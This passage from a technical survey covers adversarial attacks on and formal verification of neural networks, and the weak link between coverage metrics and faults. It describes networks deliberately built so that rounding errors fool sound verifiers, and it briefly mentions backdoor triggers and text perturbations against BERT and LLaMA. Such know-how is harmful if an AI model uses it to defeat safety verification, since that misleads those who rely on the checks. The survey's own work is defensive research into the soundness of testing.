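Zhang announces in the paper's slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, that BaB-Attack has since become part of α,β-CROWN. This makes the distinction between attack and verifier even less clear.

### Planted counterexamples

Nobody knows how many of the undecided images have adversarial examples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by training networks to have known counterexamples. It then runs strong attacks on each region with a planted counterexample, and calls the counterexample hidden only if every attack fails. Of the 26 networks, 22 have at least seven hidden counterexamples. These tend to lie very close to the decision boundary, where the network's output changes, so attacks have only a small region to find.

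The 2025 verification competition included a version of this benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues note that every query in it has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports "holds" probably has a bug. The benchmark also proves that a network can withstand strong attacks and still have adversarial examples within the radius. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary networks, because its developers trained the networks to hide their counterexamples.

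### The closest adversarial example

To find the closest adversarial example, a tester can repeat the query with different radii. The distance to that example lies between the largest radius proved to contain no adversarial examples and the distance to the closest one found so far. Each new query at the midpoint halves this gap.

For f above 4.05 from the seed (1, −0.2), an attack that starts at the seed first succeeds at a radius of about 0.3125. The true minimum is 0.29, so the attack overshoots by 8%. Starting with the bracket from 0 to 0.3125, the queries go like this:

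| Radius | Answer | New bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | holds | 0.156 to 0.3125 |
| 0.234 | holds | 0.234 to 0.3125 |
| 0.273 | holds | 0.273 to 0.3125 |
| 0.293 | violated | 0.273 to 0.293 |

Five more queries would narrow the bracket to less than 0.001. If a query times out, the bracket does not narrow, and the closest known example may not be the closest one that exists. With L0 distance, which counts changed pixels, the bracket closes completely. If a verifier proves that changing up to five pixels cannot produce an adversarial example, and there is a known example with six changed pixels, then six is the minimum.

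An incomplete verifier can give a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. On small networks without robust training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best such bound for L-infinity distance was less than half the true minimum. Their own mixed-integer verifier finds the minimum directly.

In 2017 Carlini and colleagues used repeated verifier queries to check how close an attack gets to the smallest change that produces an adversarial example. Their network for MNIST digits had three layers of 24 neurons and was 97% accurate, and they trained a second version on adversarial examples. They used ten test images with nine wrong labels each, which gave 90 cases per network and distance measure.

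Each case started with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise a combination of the distance and a penalty that applies until the network gives the input the wanted label. Reluplex then narrowed the bracket to 0.001. The table covers only the cases that Reluplex finished. L1 distance is the sum of the changes to all pixels.

| Network | Distance | Cases finished | Attack's average | Proved minimum | Average gap |
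|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

On average, the attack came fairly close, except in the row with only six cases. But in many individual cases, the closest example was 30% or 40% nearer than the attack's. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient steps that initially led away from the closest example. A small first step in the right direction fixed this, but random first steps didn't help much. These results are for a tiny network, and even there Reluplex failed to finish more than half of the standard L-infinity cases.

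Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, improved on the Carlini-Wagner attack without using a full verifier. Their method searches the network's linear regions directly. In 17 of 18 experiments, it found adversarial examples closer to the original input than Carlini-Wagner did, by up to 9%.

Proved minimum distances are most useful for judging defences. Carlini and colleagues tested two networks, and Reluplex finished on both in 35 cases. In these cases, adversarial training increased the average minimum L-infinity distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The paper reports this as a 423% improvement, but the increase is about 323%. No attack can find an adversarial example closer than a proved minimum, whereas a difference measured with an attack might disappear when a better attack is developed, as happened with several published defences. In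 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the closest adversarial example nearer, by an average of 12.8%.

### Which one to use

A gradient attack is better when a tester wants many adversarial examples quickly, for instance to retrain a network, or when any violation is enough to reject the network. It is also the only practical choice for networks too large to verify. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that even BaB-Attack isn't meant for large vision models that current verifiers can't handle.

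A verifier is worth running when the tester needs to know that no adversarial example exists, or needs the exact distance to the closest one. How the network was trained can determine whether verification is fast enough to be practical. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same design but different training, at a radius of 0.1 around each image. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the network with an average of 121 neurons that could switch on or off within that region, and 136 seconds for the one with 546.

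If a verifier can handle the network, it makes sense to run a gradient attack with many random starts first, then verify only the images for which the attack finds no adversarial example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that no verification algorithm is consistently best, so if the first verifier runs out of time on an image, a second may still give an answer.

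## When the violation exists only in the verifier's model of the network

Most verifiers model a network with real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. The hardware usually uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, though some devices use fixed-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits after the point. As a result, a counterexample from the verifier may not violate the property on the deployed network, and a property the verifier proved may not hold there.

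The verifier also rounds its own calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, point out that the satisfiability solvers people use on networks compute with inexact floating-point numbers for speed, and that mixed-integer solvers do too. A verifier can therefore return a wrong result even for its own real-number model of the network.

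### Six fractional bits

Sena and colleagues show the mismatch on the example network at the point (0.749, 0.498), where f = 2.745 and the property f ≥ 2.7 holds. They then store the numbers in fixed point with four bits for the whole part and six for the fraction, so every stored value is a multiple of 1/64 (0.015625).

The result depends on how the program converts 0.749 and 0.498 to multiples of 1/64. Truncating drops whatever is left over and gives 47/64 and 31/64. Rounding to the nearest multiple gives 48/64 and 32/64. The weights are whole numbers, so the rest of the calculation is exact and easy to do by hand:

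| Arithmetic | A's pre-activation | f | Is f ≥ 2.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 0.004 | 2.745 | yes |
| Fixed point, truncated | 0.015625 | 2.6875 | no |
| Fixed point, rounded to nearest | 0 | 2.75 | yes |

Sena and colleagues report a violation with f = 2.6867. That isn't a multiple of 1/64, so it is probably a mistake for 2.6875, and their program must truncate. The same network satisfies the property on a chip that rounds to nearest. Even with truncation, the violation depends on comparing f with an unrounded 2.7. If the program also truncates the bound to six fractional bits, it becomes 2.6875 and the property holds with equality.

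Rounding can also spoil a coverage test. The seed (0.749, 0.498) and the nearby test that switches A off, (0.749, 0.5), both become (0.75, 0.5) when rounded to the nearest 1/64, and A is off there.

In this example, f with truncation rises from 2.625 with five fractional bits to 2.6875 with six, 2.719 with seven and 2.734 with eight, so the violation disappears at seven bits.

### Ten properties at four word lengths

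Sena and colleagues then compared ESBMC with Neurify, a verifier that computes bounds from intervals and linear approximations. The network classifies MNIST digits and has two hidden layers of 24 neurons. For one test image, they set an upper limit on each of the ten outputs, and Neurify reported all ten properties as safe. In the table, ⟨2,2⟩ means two bits for the whole part and two for the fraction.

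| Output | Upper limit | ⟨2,2⟩ | ⟨4,4⟩ | ⟨8,8⟩ | ⟨16,16⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −18.77 | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2 | −7.81 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | −0.14 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 4 | −10.61 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| 5 | −36.32 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 6 | −11.54 | unsafe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 7 | −13.58 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |
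| 8 | −29.48 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 9 | −17.21 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 10 | −22.40 | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

As the number of bits grows, the number of violations goes from four to five, then returns to four and stays there. If rounding caused the violations, they should become rarer. Output 1 also goes from safe to unsafe as bits are added, and output 6 goes from unsafe to safe and back.

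Overflow probably explains much of this. Two bits for the whole part can't hold −18.77, since the lowest value they can represent is −2, or −4 if the sign has its own bit. If the program wraps out-of-range numbers around, a limit of −18.77 becomes roughly 1.2, and the output can easily stay below that. If it replaces them with the nearest value it can represent, the limit and the output may both become −2, and the property also holds. Nine of the ten limits don't fit in the ⟨2,2⟩ format and at least five don't fit in ⟨4,4⟩, so a "safe" verdict in those columns is weak evidence about the original property.

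Only the formats in the last two columns can hold every limit. Their results match each other on all ten properties and differ from Neurify's on four. Sena and colleagues attribute the violations to word length. That is possible if the true outputs lie extremely close to the limits, because a step in the ⟨16,16⟩ format is only about 0.000015. But the two tools may also have checked slightly different things, or one may have a bug. Running the four counterexamples on a fixed-point implementation and in ordinary floating point would help to settle this, but Sena and colleagues don't report doing so. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about why the results differ.

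### A sigmoid read from a table

The vowel network uses the sigmoid function, which takes a solver a long time to handle. Sena and colleagues replace it with a lookup table of 4,000 values for pre-activations between −20 and 20. The program returns 0 below that range and 1 above it.

Storing sigmoid values at intervals of 0.01 turns the smooth curve into a step function. All pre-activations within an interval get the same output, and crossing into the next interval can change the output by up to 0.0025, before any rounding of the stored values. The next layer multiplies the error by its weights and adds up the errors from several neurons. With a weight of 10, a single error of 0.0025 becomes 0.025. A solver searching for a misclassification may find an input where these errors change the classification, even though the network classifies that input correctly with the true sigmoid.

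Sena and colleagues acknowledge that the table could produce a false adversarial example. All 19 of theirs also worked in MATLAB, so the table didn't cause any of them. (If the deployed program uses the same table, its errors are part of the network's real behaviour and the counterexample is real.)

The table's code also contains a small error that could hide a counterexample. When the table index is 4,000 or more, the version with interval analysis assumes that it is at least 4,001. As printed, the code excludes pre-activations from 20 to 20.01 from the search, so the verifier could report "safe" without checking them.

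ESBMC also replaces NVIDIA's GPU libraries with simplified versions that Sena and colleagues wrote from the documentation and tested against the originals. The replacement for matrix multiplication adds the products one after another, while a GPU may add them in a different order, which can change the result in floating point. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the sum in parentheses rounds back to 16,777,216, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1.

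### "Safe" answers that fail on the deployed network

Rounding can also produce a proof for a region that contains an adversarial example. Jia and Rinard set out to find such cases for MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier that Tjeng and colleagues developed. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, picked 32 provably robust test images for each, and looked for errors like this:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove that it is robust. A copy darker by one part in ten million should no longer pass.
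2. Use the verifier to find the input in the region with almost the lowest margin.
3. Change small patches of that input at random by up to 0.0000002 per pixel, keeping a change if it lowers the margin on the deployed implementation.

They tried this on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The table shows how many of the 32 images led to an adversarial example inside a region that MIPVerify had reported as safe.

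| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN implicit multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of those successes. All the implementations run the same network with the same weights, so whether a proof holds can depend on which implementation does the arithmetic.

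Jia and Rinard deliberately darkened each image until the verifier was close to failing, so the 82 cases don't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents a stronger kind of case, in which rounding errors lead to adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

Approximate bounds give some accidental protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove a property that barely holds. But Jia and Rinard designed a network that fools CROWN too. When a layer's neurons are always on, verifiers save computation by multiplying its weights with the next layer's in advance. The deployed network runs the two layers separately, so it rounds differently. In the designed network, one neuron stays off in CROWN's calculation,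 but rounding can switch it on in deployment and change the answer.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also used rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier calculates. The attack targets the verifier's mixed-integer solver, so more careful arithmetic in the verifier would stop it.

It wouldn't stop an attack that exploits the deployment environment. The digit networks that behave differently in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic contain hidden behaviour that appears only in some environments. A verifier can correctly prove that the full-precision network has a property which the deployed network violates. The networks' designers say this misleads every sound verifier they know of. This is a serious problem for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. A team that trained its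 own network has less reason to expect deliberately hidden behaviour, though its proofs can still fail for the deployed network where the margin is very small.

Checking the actual code could in principle close the gap. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) illustrates the need with the SoftSign activation function, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x rises in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A proof that relies on exact arithmetic can therefore be wrong about the program. The paper also reports that earlier attempts to use software verifiers on neural network code had mixed results, and a bit-precise search can take many hours even on a tiny network.

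### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false proofs. *SoundnessBench*, the collection of networks with planted counterexamples, is designed to find these false proofs without a second verifier for comparison.

The difficult part is hiding the counterexample from the quick attack that many verifiers run first. Training must make the network misclassify the planted input by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else in the region, and these two goals conflict. In experiments, ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the latest attack on each input, produced no hidden counterexamples. Training on up to 300 recent attacks at once produced about six to ten out of ten. Each input consists of 10 to 75 random numbers, since the aim is to expose bugs and not to imitate a real task.

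The finished benchmark has 206 regions with hidden counterexamples and 260 without planted ones, so that a developer can't assume every correct answer is "violated". These are the false proofs it found, with counts calculated from the published percentages:

| Verifier | Type of network | Regions with hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
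| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input | average pooling | 20 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input | average pooling | 20 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh activation | 18 | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 20 | 19 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT went wrong for the same reason. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it didn't, the bounds were wrong and there was no warning. The developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers suspect the way it works with an external solver.

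*DeepGalaxy* (Xie and Zhang, 2022) checks verifiers against each other. It randomly changes a network or a property, gives the result to several verifiers and looks for disagreements. This found five bugs in Marabou, ERAN and Neurify. The developers confirmed two of them, but not the one in Neurify. The method is useful when the right answer is unknown, but as the shared library shows, two verifiers that rely on the same faulty code can agree on the same false proof.

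PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs on *SoundnessBench*, but this is only limited evidence that they are sound. On the average-pooling networks, for instance, neither verifier proved any of the regions without planted counterexamples, so they had little opportunity to produce a false proof there.

The benchmark can also miss smaller bugs. When its developers deliberately made the bounds in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT too narrow, the first false proof appeared only after they had shrunk the bounds by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. A rounding error in the seventh decimal place would be far too small for the benchmark to detect.

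### Replaying a counterexample

A tester can detect a false counterexample by replaying it, which means running the input through the deployed network only once and checking whether it lies in the region and breaks the property.

In the example network, rounding the inputs can remove a violation. Suppose the property is that f ≥ 2.7 within a radius of 0.02 around (0.749, 0.498). The point (0.729, 0.4925) is a counterexample in real numbers, with f = 2.699, but on a chip that rounds inputs to the nearest 1/64, f is 2.734 and the property holds there. Another counterexample, (0.729, 0.478), still violates the property on the same chip, with f = 2.6875.

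A tester can reduce the number of false counterexamples by requiring a larger violation. Rounding to the nearest 1/64 changes each input by at most 1/128, which can change f by at most 5/128, or about 0.039. Any input with f below 2.66 in real numbers therefore still breaks the property after rounding. The search needs a radius a little over 0.021 to find such an input, because the nearest one is farther away.

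The organisers of the verification competition, VNN-COMP, also settle disputed violations by recomputing the outputs. The recomputed result can differ slightly from the tool's own, so some tolerance for rounding is reasonable. But a generous tolerance can lead the checker to accept a violation of a property that holds. At a radius of 0.011, the lowest value of f on the example network is 2.701 and the property holds. If the checker accepts inputs up to 0.0005 outside the region, a tool can submit a point with f = 2.699 as a violation.

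The distance check needs little tolerance because it only subtracts pairs of numbers and finds the largest difference. Jia and Rinard required their inputs to lie within the radius in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so that error in the distance calculation couldn't explain the misclassification.

**The replay has to use the right software.** An input that the Winograd implementation misclassifies may be classified correctly by another implementation. Even the same system may not give exactly the same output twice. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check computations that someone else has run, lists several causes, including changes in the order of additions and in how the system schedules its work. Forcing every run to match exactly is possible, but it slows the computation and takes engineering effort. *TAO* instead accepts results within limits set separately for each type of operation.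 For a counterexample with a tiny violation, it makes sense to repeat the replay several times and report how often the network gets it wrong.

### Checking a proof

Running the network once can confirm a counterexample, but a few runs can't confirm a proof, because a proof covers every input in a region. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to two brightness steps in either direction, it has up to five possible settings, so the region can contain about 10²¹⁴⁷ images. Millions of test runs would leave almost all of them unchecked.

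Jia and Rinard reject proving the property for a slightly larger radius as a way to cover rounding errors, because nobody knows in advance how large the effect of rounding will be, and the designer of a network can scale it up. Rounding every bound in the pessimistic direction is sounder, but the verifier then has to account for how the deployed software calculates, and switching to Winograd or to a chip with lower precision can invalidate the proof. They also suggest quantised networks, which restrict weights and activations to a coarse set of values so that the verifier and the deployed program can compute exactly the same result.

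A proof certificate is a record of the reasoning behind a "holds" result that a separate, simpler program can check. For f ≥ 2.7 within a radius of 0.01, a complete certificate fits on a few lines:

```
ReLU(2x − 3y) ≥ 2x − 3y
ReLU(x + 4y)  ≥ x + 4y
so f ≥ 3x + y ≥ 3 × 0.739 + 0.488 = 2.705
```

The checker confirms that each line follows and does the arithmetic exactly, without having to search for anything. If the verifier used branch and bound, the certificate needs an argument like this for every remaining piece of the problem, plus evidence that the pieces cover the whole region. The certificate can become very large when the verifier splits on many neurons.

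A valid certificate rules out a bug in the verifier, but it doesn't cover rounding in deployment unless it includes a bound on the rounding error. That bound is easy to add here. Truncating to n fractional bits lowers each input by less than 1/2ⁿ, so 3x + y falls by less than 4/2ⁿ. With ten bits, the bound is about 0.004, and the property still holds. With six bits, it is 0.0625, which is too large for the certificate to prove the property for the deployed network.

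Some verifiers produce certificates, but *SoundnessBench* notes that these verifiers are tied to one base verifier and can't check the results of most others. Another option is to prove that the checking software itself is correct. The references in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) include a formally verified robustness certifier, as well as a mixed-integer method designed to be sound for floating-point networks.

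## Whether inputs that raise coverage reveal more faults

Coverage queries help to find faults only if inputs that exercise new internal behaviour are more likely to get wrong answers than other inputs. We have good reason to expect this in ordinary software, because a bug in a line of code can't show up until a test runs that line. But Usman and colleagues point out that every test of a neural network exercises almost every neuron, and the neurons' values are what change between tests. The argument from software therefore doesn't apply to neural networks.

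### Opposite directions from the same seed

On the example network, the nearest input that changes the activation pattern and the nearest input that violates the property lie in different directions from the seed (0.749, 0.498). Lowering x by 0.0008 and raising y by the same amount brings neuron A exactly to its switching point. The output f falls only from 2.745 to 2.7434, which is still well above the 2.7 that the property f ≥ 2.7 requires.

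To break the property, the tester has to lower both coordinates by just over 0.01125. This doesn't switch either neuron on or off, and it raises A's pre-activation from 0.004 to about 0.015, further from the point where A would switch off. The failing input (0.737, 0.486), with f = 2.697, adds nothing to neuron coverage because the seed already reaches 100%. The noisy "U", by contrast, added sign-sign coverage without changing the network's answer.

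The result from one seed could be due to chance, so the table covers the whole square of radius 0.02. It gives the share of inputs that break a property, calculated by hand from the areas of the regions.

| Property | Inputs with A off (new pattern) | Inputs with A on (seed's pattern) |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ 2.7 | 3.3% fail | 12.3% fail |
| f ≤ 2.8 | 26.4% fail | 6.2% fail |

Inputs with the new pattern fail about a quarter as often as the others for the first property, and about four times as often for the second. A tester who knows only that A has switched off can't tell which case applies, and so has no general reason to expect inputs with new patterns to fail more often.

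### Separating coverage from the search for errors

Sun and colleagues reported that 2.4% to 21.1% of their coverage-driven test pairs were adversarial, and DeepConcolic also found some adversarial examples. These results show that searching for coverage can reveal faults. To tell whether the coverage goal helps, we'd also need to know how many faults are found by equally small changes made without it.

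Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, suggest that earlier coverage-driven methods found faults because their searches were aimed at adversarial examples, rather than because they raised coverage. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples spread throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. If errors are nearly everywhere in that space, a search doesn't need to reach new parts of it to find them.

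Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this by adding a coverage goal to two gradient attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. For Carlini-Wagner, the quantity to minimise becomes roughly:

```
c · (attack loss) + (size of the change) + λ · (unevenness of activations)
```

The last term is low when the neurons in a layer all have similar activations, so it pushes inactive neurons to switch on. The weight λ sets how much this term counts compared with fooling the network.

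They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks with between 478 and 563,210 neurons. Six of the networks classify digits or small photographs, and two choose a steering angle for a car. For every combination of network, attack and one of four activation thresholds, they compared neuron coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. They also measured how natural the images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. Each comparison produced 64 results:

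| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking inputs | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenly spread answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The answers became less evenly spread across classes because some classes activate more neurons than others. An attack designed to activate more neurons therefore pushes images towards those classes.

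Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer detected defects. Their correlations support the weaker claim that coverage does not reliably predict defect detection. Many of the 33 negative correlations are close to zero. If we average over the networks for each attack and threshold, seven of the eight averages lie between −0.08 and 0.10, and the eighth is −0.38. Both strong positive correlations come from one ten-layer digit network under the Carlini-Wagner attack. A similar five-layer network has weak negative correlations in the same two settings.

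The attacks' average success rate fell steadily, from 65% with λ = 0 to 35% with λ = 100,000. Some of this fall comes from the method itself, because an attack with a second goal has to give up some success at the first. But this limitation applies even more to a verifier's coverage query, which has no output goal at all.

The added term also raised coverage only modestly, by an average of 17% of the original coverage at a threshold of 0.2, so the study doesn't show what a much larger increase would do. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation, not causation. They don't consider neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the objective of test generation.

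### Coverage, robustness and retraining

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and then retrained each three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time. They measured robustness partly with the CLEVER score, which estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

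Neuron coverage had a rank correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER robustness scores, where −1 means opposite rankings and 0 means no relation. So the networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. The only positive correlation between any coverage criterion and robustness was weak. It occurred on CIFAR-10, for the share of neurons that exceed their highest training-data value during testing.

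The study ran the same test images through all the networks for each dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. This is good evidence that a coverage figure doesn't show how robust a network is, but it leaves open whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults in a given network.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares coverage with the number of faults in 210 combinations of six model-dataset pairs, seven coverage criteria and five test-set sizes. Significant positive correlations were rare, and no criterion had them consistently.

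Testers also retrain networks on generated inputs to try to make them more robust. Dong and colleagues found no positive relation between how much the new adversarial examples raised coverage and how much retraining improved robustness. They suggest this may be because retraining can produce what is effectively a new network, whereas fixing a bug in ordinary software leaves the rest of the program unchanged. However, all their new examples came from attacks, so they didn't test retraining on inputs that a solver had generated for coverage.

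Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-driven generation with gradient-based generation and found the coverage-driven method less effective at both uncovering defects and improving robustness. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended the study and confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective. These results favour an attack or an output query over a coverage query for testers who want to find misclassifications or remove them by training.

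### Finer criteria

A defender of coverage can reply that most of this evidence concerns neuron coverage, which is a crude criterion. Finer ones look at the values a neuron takes. They start from the range of a neuron's values on the training data:

- K-multisection coverage divides the range into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts values above or below the range.
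- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only values above it.
- Top-k coverage doesn't use the range. It counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

K-multisection and boundary coverage are harder to exhaust than neuron and top-k coverage. On the digit network LeNet-5, Usman and colleagues found that a tenth of the standard test set reached the same neuron and top-k coverage as the full set, while k-multisection and boundary coverage kept rising as they added more images.

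Usman and colleagues then checked whether 14 versions of the criteria, including the four MC/DC-style ones, respond to better test sets. They kept the number of images fixed and changed only what kind of images the set contained:

| Change to the test set | Versions with higher coverage |
|---|---|
| From one digit class to ten | 11 of 14 |
| Up to 10% adversarial images | 10 of 14 |
| Up to 10% images with a backdoor trigger | 5 of 14 |

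A backdoor trigger is a small mark, here a white square in the corner, that makes a network trained on poisoned data give an answer the attacker chose. No version of neuron coverage or of the MC/DC-style criteria responded usefully to images with the trigger, and some decreased. The criteria that did respond were k-multisection with 10 or 1,000 sections, top-k with k = 1,000, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage.

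Finer criteria therefore do better than neuron coverage, but strictness alone doesn't make a criterion useful. Sign-sign cover stayed at 0% in both the class and backdoor experiments, so it was the same for good and bad test sets.

A more serious problem with the adversarial result is that the size of the image changes alone might explain it. In the clean set, hardly any image pushed a neuron outside its training range. With 100 adversarial images in the set, at least one neuron left its range on about 69 images. The adversarial images had L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, which is large for MNIST, and harmless noise of that size might also push neurons out of range. To rule this out, Usman and colleagues would have needed a second set of equally altered images that the network still classifies correctly.

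### Errors against harmless noise in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied this control to language models. These models are transformers, which combine information from all the tokens (words or word parts) in a text. They treated the outputs of a transformer's main processing steps as neurons and averaged each neuron's value over all the tokens. They tested seven criteria on models including BERT, T5 and LLaMA.

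The classification experiments used 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, plus two altered sets of the same size with small changes to letters or words, such as "How" becoming "Htow". The model's answer stays the same on the first altered set and becomes wrong on the second. If coverage responds to errors, the second set should raise it more than the first.

The table shows how much each set added to coverage for decoder-only models, the type that includes LLaMA. All figures are in percentage points.

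| Criterion | Added by harmless changes | Added by errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| K-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Layer-wise | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Errors raise boundary coverage by 22 points, but harmless changes raise it by almost exactly as much, so boundary coverage is a poor error detector. Neuron coverage at the high threshold looks better here, but its advantage shrinks to 0.2 points for the other two types of transformer.

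Ren and colleagues report that errors raise coverage more than harmless changes do, by an average of 0.32% in their abstract and 0.28% in their results. Averaging the 33 printed combinations of criterion setting and model type gives increases of 4.6 points for harmless changes and 4.8 for errors. On any of these figures, nearly all the extra coverage comes from the texts being new, not from their being wrong. The difference isn't pure chance, since 16 of the 26 statistical tests were significant, but it is too small to help much in choosing test inputs.

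Averaging over tokens may hide some of the effect. If one changed word strongly activates a neuron in a 20-word sentence, the other words lower the average. Ren and colleagues also left out sign-sign cover, because the computation it needs grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons. Their result therefore can't show whether the MC/DC-style criteria respond to errors in language models.

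### Measuring whole layers instead of single neurons

The last two criteria in the table are based on another defence of coverage, which holds that the useful information is in how neurons vary together. Layer-wise coverage, or NLC, computes the covariance between every pair of neurons in a layer and adds up the absolute values. A test set scores highly if it makes the neurons vary a lot.

Adding a test can therefore lower the score. If a neuron outputs 0 on one test and 10 on another, the variance is 25. A third test with an output of 6 lowers the variance to about 17, even if that test exposes a serious error. In the language-model study, adding adversarial texts lowered NLC in every case. A variant called NLC+ leaves out tests that would lower the score, but its result then depends on the order in which the tests arrive. Neither version responded significantly more to errors than to harmless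 changes.

Causality-aware coverage estimates which neurons influence which others and counts the links that the test set reveals. Only this criterion and strong neuron activation coverage showed a statistically significant bias toward errors in all three types of model at every setting tried. The effect for causality-aware coverage was tiny, between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points.

Distribution-aware criteria compare a new input's activations with those of the training data and give surprising inputs higher scores. The 210 configurations in the black-box study included two such criteria, which also didn't consistently track faults. A more positive result comes from Yan and co-authors (2020), whose study is separate from the one that Yang and colleagues repeated. They found that structural criteria, which count events inside the network, complement non-structural ones such as surprise. This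 supports using several measures together, though each could still be a poor guide to errors by itself.

### Coverage as a guide to diversity

The best argument for coverage is that it can check whether a test set is varied. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence that it reveals errors. Ren and colleagues found that coverage tracked how widely the texts were distributed in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they covered the classes in 30 of 33. In the experiment by Usman and colleagues, 11 of 14 versions of the coverage measure were highest for the set with all ten digits. The network's accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5% on all the sets, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed that some of them lacked most of the digits.

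This defence is weak for a verifier's coverage queries, though. A query with a small radius returns a near copy of the seed, usually with the same correct answer, so the new input can raise coverage without adding a new class or a new kind of text or image. This may make coverage less useful, because a tester can no longer assume that high coverage came from varied data.

Coverage can also guide a search for errors. When Ren and colleagues used it to choose among possible text changes, the production of adversarial examples rose by 4.56% according to their abstract and 3.35% according to their introduction. Both gains are small, and measuring coverage on a large transformer takes a lot of computation.

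### Activation changes as a warning sign

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, use changes inside the network to detect adversarial examples rather than to find inputs that activate new neurons. They add small random noise to an input and measure how much the neurons' outputs change, which they call the neuron coverage change rate. Adversarial examples usually lie close to the boundary between two answers, so Pu and colleagues expect noise to disturb them more than clean inputs. A high rate would then be a sign that someone has tampered with the input.

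Despite its name, the rate measures how sensitive neurons' outputs are, not which neurons switch on or off. Pu and colleagues first showed that it was higher for ordinary networks than for networks trained to resist attacks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

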